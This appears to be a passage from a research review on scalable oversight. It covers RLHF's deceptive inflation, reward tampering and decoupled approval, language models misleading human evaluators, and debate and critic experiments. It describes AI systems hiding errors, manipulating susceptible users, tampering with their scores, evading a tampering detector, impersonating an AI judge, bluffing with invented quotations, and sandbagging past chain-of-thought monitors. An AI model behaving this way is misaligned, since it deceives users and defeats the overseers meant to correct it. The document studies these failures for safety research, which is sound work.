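- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher E⁺ and a higher average score than the reference.
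- A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower E⁻ and a lower average true value than the reference.

Deceptive inflation occurs when a policy scores better while the overseer overestimates it more, whether or not there is any intention to deceive. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly hour with an adviser describing the past week's work, when 15 minutes would be enough. The adviser is better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

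Their main theorem is that when neither RLHF's best policy nor the truly best policy is best by the other's standard, RLHF's policy must show at least one of the two failures. For any policy, average score minus average true value equals E⁺ − E⁻. RLHF's policy has a higher average score and a lower average true value than the truly best policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. This requires a higher E⁺, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower E⁻, which is overjustification. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, and it doesn't estimate how often the two policies differ or how much value is lost when they do.

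### An installation that fails quietly

In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to install the drivers for a graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Installing the drivers is worth 1. Trying to install CUDA adds 10 if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure this way subtracts another 1 because the overseer would rather know about it.

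A successful installation appears in the log whether or not the agent hides failures. A hidden failure leaves the same log as an agent that stopped after installing the drivers. The overseer's suspicion is the probability they assign, on seeing that log, to the agent having hidden a failure. The table shows two cases that Lang and colleagues tested. In the first, CUDA has a 50% chance of installing successfully and the overseer's suspicion is 50%. In the second, the chance of success is 10% and the suspicion is 90%.

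| What the agent does after the drivers | First case: true value | First case: score | Second case: true value | Second case: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first case, the agent should try CUDA with errors visible. But the evaluator gives an ambiguous log 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2, and a visible failure −4. Hiding the failure raises the average score from 3.5 to 4.5, so RLHF selects the policy that hides it. This policy is an example of deceptive inflation because its average overestimation is 1.5, compared with zero for the policy that leaves errors visible.

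A more suspicious overseer could prevent this, because hiding errors no longer benefits the agent once suspicion exceeds 5/6. But in the second case, high suspicion causes the opposite mistake, called overjustification. The agent should stop, because CUDA will probably fail. However, stopping leaves a log that looks like a cover-up, so it scores −4.4. RLHF therefore selects an agent that tries CUDA with errors visible, which loses 2.5 on average but shows that it isn't hiding errors.

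The overseer cannot fix the second case by being more suspicious. An agent that tries CUDA with errors hidden either succeeds visibly, which scores 11, or leaves the same log as an agent that stopped. Its average score is therefore higher than the score for stopping, whatever the overseer believes about that log. This holds whenever CUDA's chance of success is above zero but below one in three, the range where stopping is best.

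In a second example, an agent installs Python, worth 1, and can then try to install NumPy, a package of mathematical tools. The attempt has a 50% chance of success, which is worth another 5. Failure reduces the value by 1 and always shows in the log. A successful installation normally leaves no message, so it looks the same as not trying. The agent can also produce a long report of its success, which reduces the value by 1 because the overseer doesn't want to read it. Trying to install NumPy without the report is best, with an average true value of 3. If the overseer thinks there is a 90% chance that silence means success, an agent that skips NumPy scores 5.5, and RLHF selects that agent. If the overseer thinks the chance is only 10%, RLHF selects the agent that writes the long report.

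Both gaps do damage because the agent can choose what reaches the log, even if it has no control over whether things go well. Lang and colleagues also show that training can favour policies that hide bad luck and accept a loss to reveal good luck. Misjudgment alone isn't enough to cause harm. They describe a truly optimal policy that the overseer overestimates, and a suboptimal one that the overseer underestimates.

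### Correcting for what the overseer believes

The problem comes partly from how RLHF uses the feedback. If designers knew what the overseer believed, they could treat each comparison as evidence about the runs the overseer had in mind and try to recover the true values from that evidence.

Lang and colleagues give an exact condition for when an overseer's comparisons can determine the true values of runs. Suppose we add an amount to each run's value. The overseer's choices stay the same if, for every possible observation, the added amounts average to zero under the overseer's belief about which run produced it. In the model, a run's value is the sum of rewards for the states it passes through, so the added amounts must be sums of this kind too. If only amounts that are all zero meet both conditions, unlimited comparisons determine the true values up to a constant. Otherwise, some *ambiguity*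 remains that no amount of feedback can remove.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose the overseer thinks both cases are equally likely. Each success is worth 11, but values of 21 for success with messages suppressed and 1 for ordinary success would give the same average and the same choices. A training process that produced those values would teach the agent to suppress messages, even with a perfect model of the overseer.

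The NumPy example has no ambiguity. The values of stopping and of other clear runs share the same state rewards, and we can tell from the clear runs that stopping after Python is worth 1. When the overseer is 90% sure that silence means success, the quiet log scores 5.5. The value x of a quiet installation must then satisfy 0.9x + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5, so x = 6, which is correct.

In simulations with an artificial overseer, ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four settings that Lang and colleagues tested, two from each example. The corrected version chose the right policy in three. In one of those three, the theory predicted that ambiguity would remain, and they attributed the success to luck. They also proved that when the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the values, small enough errors in the assumed model of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the recovered values. But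 when ambiguity remains, some values that fit the feedback can lead to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF would select.

The correction also requires the training process to have information that the overseer lacks. After recovering how bad a hidden failure is, the process still needs data on which runs contained one so that it can lower their scores. The simulation provides that data, but a developer who has only the log doesn't have it.

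Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people judge a run by its *features*, such as whether a program is valid or simple, because people don't assign probabilities to everything that might have happened inside a computer. They cite an early RLHF experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes gave positive feedback because they thought the hand was holding a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. A training process that modeled the evaluators' beliefs could credit their approval to grasping.

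In this version, each feature has a weight. A run's true value is the sum of its actual features times their weights, and its score is the same sum with the features the overseer believes it has. Finding the weights from the scores is like solving simultaneous equations. Lang and Forré prove that the scores determine the true values if each possible run's list of actual features is a linear combination (a weighted sum) of the feature lists the overseer perceives.

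One of their examples involves code that may contain a security vulnerability. Suppose, with invented weights, that valid code is worth 1 and a vulnerability is worth −5. An overseer who misses the vulnerability in a valid program gives it a score of 1. If the overseer misses every vulnerability, the scores are consistent with any weight for vulnerabilities, even a positive one. But if the overseer notices a vulnerability in another valid program and gives it a score of −4, the weight must be −5. The training process can then correct the first program's score from 1 to −4, even though the overseer still thinks that program is fine.

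This lets a better-informed training process use an imperfect overseer, as long as the overseer recognises each kind of problem at least some of the time. It doesn't help with a problem that the overseer never recognises, which is the case that worried Christiano and Taylor most. Correcting for such a problem requires prior knowledge about the weights, such as knowing that one feature is exactly as bad as another is good.

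Nobody has a complete list of the features that people care about, so Lang and Forré looked for a condition that doesn't require one. A substitute model *covers* the true one if it can reproduce every combination of true values and scores that the true model allows. If the substitute covers the true model and has no ambiguity, it recovers the correct values. They propose building a substitute from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may contain human concepts in a form that linear operations can extract. The proposal is preliminary. A richer set of features is more likely to cover what people care about, but it has at least as much ambiguity as the true model, so removing that ambiguity may take more varied feedback.

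### When the agent can change the score itself

An agent may also be able to affect the process that produces or records its score. For instance, an assistant rewarded in training for its user's satisfaction may gain by making the user easier to satisfy. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed a change to approval training that can remove this incentive.

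In ordinary approval training, the agent takes an action and receives a score for it. If the action corrupts the score, the agent learns to repeat it. In *decoupled approval*, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to score the other, called the query. Training then adjusts the policy using only that score.

Suppose an agent chooses between working, which the overseer scores 1, and tampering, which the overseer scores 0. Tampering adds 10 to the next score the agent receives. At the start, the agent does each half the time. With ordinary approval, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so training favours tampering. With decoupled approval, the agent's tampering adds 10 to half of all scores, whichever action the query is about. Queries about working therefore average 1 + 5 = 6, and queries about tampering average 0 + 5 =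 5. Working is ahead by 1, as it would be if no scores were corrupted.

The general proof uses the same cancellation. Let k be the query, R(k) its honest score, c the corruption and π(k) the probability that the policy chooses k. A standard policy-gradient method changes the policy in the direction ∇log π(k), which makes k more likely, by an amount proportional to the score. The average change is

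E[(R(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[R(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)].

The corruption separates from the rest because it depends on the action taken, which the agent drew independently of the query. The last factor is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely. Only the honest score therefore affects the average change. Decoupling turns the corruption in individual scores into noise that more data can average out.

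This works only if the corruption adds the same amount to every query. Uesato and colleagues think that assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score only for queries about themselves, such as persuading the overseer that such persuasion is helpful. In the numerical example, suppose tampering adds 10 only to queries about tampering, and the agent tampers a fraction f of the time. Scores for queries about tampering then average 10f, while scores for queries about working still average 1. Training favours tampering if f is above 10%. Below that, training makes tampering less frequent, which supports their hope that the method could still work if such actions start out rare enough.

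Decoupling also assumes that the overseer judges each query accurately, taking its long-term consequences into account. If a patch has a flaw that the reviewer can't see, it gets the same undeserved score whether it is a query or an action. Judging queries may be harder, because the overseer has to imagine the results of an action that the agent didn't take. Decoupling protects the channel through which approval reaches the agent, even if the overseer doesn't recognise tampering, but it gives the overseer no more information for judging the agent's work.

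Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world in which the distance between two blocks represents the agent's score, and the agent can move the blocks. Its task is to collect small apples worth 1 each and then unlock a door to reach a large apple worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed score ever differed from the correct one by more than 10.

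| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, score out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

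(Q-learning and policy gradients are two standard families of algorithm. Q-learning estimates the value of each action, while policy gradients adjust the probabilities directly.)

Most of the improvement came from scoring actions one at a time, as MONA does, but such an agent still tampers when it comes across an opportunity. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. With policy gradients, tampering fell to 6%, the same rate as for an agent that never trained on the corruptible score and so had nothing to gain from tampering.

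When Uesato and colleagues tested the detector on an ordinary agent it hadn't seen before, it caught every episode with tampering. They then trained a new agent with the detector's output as a penalty, and that agent eventually tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes. A test can be almost perfect on the behaviour it was built to detect and still miss behaviour that an agent learns when trained against it.

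These results are encouraging about incentives but provide little evidence about human approval. The simulated overseer was a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards, so its approval reflected almost exactly which actions were good. Each result is also an average over only two training runs.

### Learning a goal without steering what is learned

An agent that learns its goal while it works can also gain by influencing what it learns. AI researcher Stuart Armstrong called a learning process *unbiased* if the agent's behaviour can't change the average of the goals it ends up with.

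Suppose a client is equally likely to want a short summary or a full report. If the agent delivers the kind of document the client wants, a summary is worth 10 to the client and a report is worth 2. The wrong kind is worth nothing. The agent can ask a neutral question, which reveals which document the client wants. It can instead ask a leading question, and 80% of the clients who want a report will then say that a summary would be fine. It can also toss a coin and treat the result as the client's wish.

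| How the agent settles the goal | Chance it settles on a summary | Average value by the goal it settles on | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 50% | 6 | 6 |
| Leading question | 90% | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 6 | 3 |

An agent that maximises value as measured by whichever goal it ends up with will ask the leading question. Armstrong's condition rules this out because asking the question moves the average goal from an even split to 90% summaries. The same principle applies to honest evidence, which nobody can expect in advance to move their beliefs in a particular direction. An agent that can predict such a shift is therefore steering what it learns.

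But the coin toss also passes this test, and the agent has no reason to prefer the neutral question to the coin toss. Armstrong therefore considered a stronger condition, that the learning process be *uninfluenceable*. This requires the goal to depend on a fact that the agent can't change, such as what the client wanted before the conversation began, and the coin toss doesn't meet this requirement. Such a fact is hard to identify in practice, because much of what people want forms while they talk to whoever is helping them.

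Uesato and colleagues note that a design by Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke uses a similar kind of decoupling. In that design, a question-answering system never learns from feedback on an answer that its human supervisor has read, so it can't get any reward by using its answers to influence people.

### What happened to human evaluators

The theory shows that training can exploit gaps in what an overseer sees, but experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary training does so with real people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two kinds of task where they could check whether answers were correct.

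In the first, a language model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people experienced in this kind of reading, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. They judged answers to 250 questions of each kind, written by the model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them.

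The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. The task-specific one learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the general one learned from the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models. For the programming task, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. They had noticed that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

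| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval, percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three set-ups. If evaluators' mistakes had only added noise to the reward, training would have progressed more slowly, but it would not have favored more convincing wrong answers. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators got more than half their judgments wrong.

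Wen and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations for why people accepted more wrong answers after training. They measured acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't account for the rise. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after training, so the rise didn't come from a few gullible people. The evaluators didn't try less hard either. Readers used the full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training. When the researchers instead trained models on actual correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the fault lay in the approval reward.

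After RLHF, the model argued for wrong answers more consistently and with more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Its faulty programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for. Lang and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence of behaviour consistent with deceptive inflation. The figures fit their definition, because the score and the share of wrong answers that people accepted both rose.

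Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the wrong programs by examining the model's internal activity. Other researchers had used a similar method to detect faulty code from a model deliberately trained to write it, with almost perfect accuracy. On the model that had gone through ordinary RLHF, the method did little better than guessing. This result counts against the view that developers can find out what an agent knows by examining its internal activity, although it concerns only one method. The model may also have had no internal record of being wrong. Training could have favoured a persuasive style without the model ever working out which of its answers were false, much as in Wei Dai's argument about flaws that nobody knows about.

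The programming result is weaker evidence about approval than the reading results, because its reward was a stand-in with an obvious gap. A program could pass two simple tests and fail the rest. But the stand-in's correlation with people's judgments was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. The models had only about 7 billion parameters and the time limits were short, so the experiment doesn't establish how people would do with more time, or how much more a stronger model would mislead them. It does show that the effect can appear under standard training, without a reward designed to produce it.

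In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. An audit that samples ordinary conversations could easily miss this. Because the users were simulated, the study shows that training can produce this behaviour if such users exist, but not how many real people would respond in the same way.

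## Whether assistance lets a weaker evaluator keep up

In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the evaluators whom RLHF misled worked alone. Developers could give such evaluators an AI assistant that looks for errors, or a second AI system that argues against the one that gave the answer. This should work if judging an answer takes much less ability than producing one, because a little help could then make up for a large difference in ability between the evaluator and the system.

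In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the correct behaviour. "Easier" can mean that evaluation takes less labour, needs fewer insights, or is less difficult in the complexity-theory sense. If so, people could train agents to do things that people can't do themselves, and use those agents to help evaluate more capable ones. Leike and colleagues mention yes-or-no questions as an exception, since checking a bare "yes" means answering the question. They think the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to write.

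Obfuscated arguments and the query puzzle are exceptions because in both, a bad answer is easy to produce and practically impossible to expose.

Even when the assumption is true, the matching condition may not hold. A reviewer may find patches far easier to judge than to write and still miss a flaw the agent knows about. To meet the condition, the evaluator has to learn, with help, what the agent knows about the particular action. The clearest evidence against this view would be a judge who has all the agent's data and a helper as capable as the agent, but still rewards answers the agent could tell were wrong.

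### Missing information and missing skill

A judge may lack information the agent has seen, or may lack the skill to work out what follows from it. A helper can quote the relevant passage to a judge who hasn't read a story, but quoting a proof doesn't help a judge who has already read all of it and can't follow it. The argument about logical facts concerns a lack of skill, so an experiment that hides a text from the judge doesn't test that argument.

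Many of the early debate experiments used QuALITY, a set of reading comprehension questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Khan and co-authors (2024) found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges in this setting, and that optimising the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the debaters against each other, again with a judge who couldn't see the story.

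Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues unopposed for one answer. The choice of judge can distort this comparison. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge in one earlier study accepted the lone consultant's answer about 90% of the time. The follow-up by Arnesen and co-authors used a judge trained to be calibrated, and debate still did better than consultancy.

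In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage. Some of the earlier gains therefore probably came from finding evidence rather than checking it better. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, a 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton, extended the experiments to mathematics, code, logic and questions about images. On tasks without a hidden text, where the judges lacked only skill, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

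### What a critic adds when the judge can see everything

Critiques are simpler than debates because a second model only has to comment on the first one's answer. Elasky and co-authors cite earlier studies in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and in code, although the critics also invented some flaws. In one of those studies, led by William Saunders in 2022, larger models were better critics, but their answers were also harder to criticise. Whether assistance lets a weaker evaluator keep up depends on whether models get better at criticising faster than their answers get harder to criticise.

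Elasky and colleagues tested critics on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. One copy of a stronger model proposed an answer, and another copy said whether it agreed and why. The judge saw the whole problem and the proposed answer, so its only disadvantage was skill. The table gives the share of problems each model solved alone and the change in the judge's accuracy compared with consultancy. Accuracy here is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

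| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

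(With a simpler prompt, the gain in the top row was 7.3 points.)

The difference in solving ability doesn't explain which judges benefited. In the two pairings with no significant gain, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it had little to add. After reading the critic's view, those judges also checked answers much less often and tended to summarise the critic's claims without testing them. Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate helps if the critic is the better evaluator and the judge verifies its claims, but they treat this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

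In the three successful pairings, the judge accepted wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected about as many right ones as before. This matters for training because accepting a wrong answer rewards the agent for it. Most of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. However, the critics were free to agree with the proposed answer and weren't trained to win. The experiment shows that a cooperative critic can transfer some of its skill to the judge, but it is an easier test than one where the critic gains by misleading the judge.

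Very weak judges may do better with a collaborative format than with debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two AI consultants work through their disagreement step by step. With GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 as consultants, the weakest judges did 6.3% better with the collaborative procedure, while two stronger groups did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. A weak judge may find it easier to follow an agreed account than to decide between two sophisticated arguments. But if both consultants make the same mistake, their agreement will hide it.

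### Debate with human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 human judges in total. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aviation and mirror life. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters knew far more about these topics than the judges did, though neither had a hidden source text. The judges therefore lacked information as well as skill, and many of the questions were about facts that nobody could work out by reasoning alone.

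Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy changed it little, from 51.3% to 48.8%. This comparison overstates the benefit of debate because its judges started below 50%, and random guessing would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, 53 of whom were right after the debate. If 92 people guessed at random, they would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The experiment is better evidence that debate weakens mistaken beliefs than that it leads people to the truth. Weighted voting among several judges gave a stronger result, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

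AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also let panels of similar AI judges discuss their answers. A correct minority gave up its answer more often than an incorrect one, but the reverse was true in more diverse panels.

### What happens as the gap grows

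In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how an overseer's chance of winning against an opponent depends on the difference in their abilities. They had many models play four games, each between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it. They rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player 400 points behind is expected to win about one game in 11. They measured general ability with Elo scores from Chatbot Arena.

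They then considered a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which is then trusted to oversee the next. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each succeed 70% of the time give a 49% chance overall. The table shows the predicted success rates for the best number of steps when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

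| Game | The overseer's task | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player with a secret role | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games only because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. All four rates are extrapolated from fitted lines and generally fall as the target system gets stronger.

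The backdoor game is the most relevant to logical facts because the overseer can read the whole program, whereas the judge in debates about a text couldn't read the source. Greater general ability helped models more with planting backdoors than with finding them, but Engels and colleagues found that this was because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. A working backdoor from a stronger model was no harder to detect than one from a weaker model. The low success rate is therefore not evidence that more capable agents hide things better, at least for these short programs. The models were also following instructions to deceive and had not been trained to get past the overseer.

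### Training against an assisted judge

A judge, like the tampering detector in REALab, may become less reliable once a model trains against it. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated such training with best-of-n sampling, using a weaker judge's scores to select answers. The judge saw the full problem, so its only disadvantage was lower skill. The main tests covered 28 questions in programming, formal proofs and ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, with Sonnet 4.6 as the debater. On the programming problems, stronger selection raised the judge's scores but lowered true accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. On the puzzles, selection by the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points, so a weak judge can be good enough without a critic.

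Selecting the most effective critiques did not measurably improve accuracy over using an ordinary critique. Adding a round in which the first model replied to the critic helped with programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal proofs. Arcadia Alignment notes that best-of-n can't reveal tricks that a model learns on one question and then uses on all the others.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, looked for such tricks by training a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge gives the score. The judge here was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress. The judge saw the whole problem and could solve about 66%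 of such problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that rate and soon passed it.

When the judge worked alone, the model's score kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, doing so in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

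In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which scored more when the judge rejected the answer. The judge's verdicts stayed correlated with the truth for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The peak was 72.6% with the judge alone, and a model trained directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The added stability matters more than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

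Unequal training speeds complicate the comparison. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep debate stable, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. The debate version was therefore optimised less over the same number of steps, which may account for some of its stability. But matches between earlier and later versions suggest that both players stopped improving after about 40% of training, so slow learning probably isn't the whole explanation.

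The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, whether it was right or wrong. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but restrict what a critic can explain. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads players to hack the judge by default unless developers restrict them. They describe concurrent work on easier problems, where accuracy rose but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections.

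They also widened the skill gap by preventing the judge from reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The judge then became less reliable with or without a critic. A critic slowed the decline, and letting the first model reply slowed it further, nearly restoring the accuracy reached with the ordinary judge. Discouragingly, the critic often bluffed, and it made up quotations from the answer it was criticising.

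In a smaller experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic using the right answers. The critic learned to give correct verdicts reasonably well when rewarded for doing so itself, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have changed its verdicts too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from. Either way, an assistant that can identify what is wrong with an action doesn't automatically enable its overseer to identify it.

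These results concern logical facts, since the answer to a mathematics problem follows from its statement. They are evidence against the strongest form of the pessimistic view, because help reduced the errors that training exploited. But the ordinary judge could already solve two-thirds of the problems, so the gap was much smaller than in the query puzzle.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the judge saw the model's answer but not its *chain of thought*, the private reasoning the model wrote first. Showing an overseer this reasoning could reveal results the overseer would never find alone, as a record of the agent's queries could in the query puzzle. This works only if the text contains the considerations that determined the answer.

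Developers already use chains of thought to look for misbehaviour. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI says the practice has helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour, and several of those researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called it valuable but "fragile". OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, says Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The accompanying model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial".

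OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. In these tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught and sometimes got past monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of encoded reasoning hidden in ordinary text, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. The decline therefore doesn't show that Astra conceals things in normal use, but it does mean that overseers can't assume this source of information will improve as agents become more capable.

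### An experiment that could separate the views

Under the matching condition, training changes the average score and the average true value by the same amount. Researchers can test this where they know the true value and keep it out of training. They would need a judge clearly weaker than the agent but with access to the same data, assisted by a helper as capable as the agent. They would train the agent on the judge's score until it stopped improving, tracking the gap between the score and the true value throughout. Repeating this with progressively weaker judges would show how large a difference in skill the helper can make up for.

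Kenton and colleagues' experiment has most of these features. A more decisive version would compare methods at equal amounts of optimisation, measured by how far the agent has moved from its starting policy. It would also need larger skill gaps and a separate test of whether the helper can recognise the agent's errors. Any word limit, penalty or stopping point would need to be chosen without using the true values.

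| Result as training continues | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Score and truth rise together, even with much weaker judges | An assisted overseer can know enough |
| The gap grows, though the helper can recognise the errors | The knowledge is available, and developers need better ways to convey it |
| The gap grows, and the helper can't recognise the errors | Agents or training find things that no available overseer sees |
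| The gap stays small up to a predictable point and then grows | Limiting optimisation can work |

As with the patches, a good result would cover only the actions that training tried.

Suitable tasks are also hard to find. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky's team reports abandoning several datasets because too many of the supposedly correct answers were wrong, and finding others too easy for current models. Researchers can instead start from a known answer and build the problem around it, for example by multiplying two primes and asking for the factors, or by planting a flaw in a program. They could then make the problem harder for the judge in small steps and see where assistance stops helping. Such tasks would still leave out most of the work for which developers need approval scores, such as research plans and business advice, where nobody knows the right answer.
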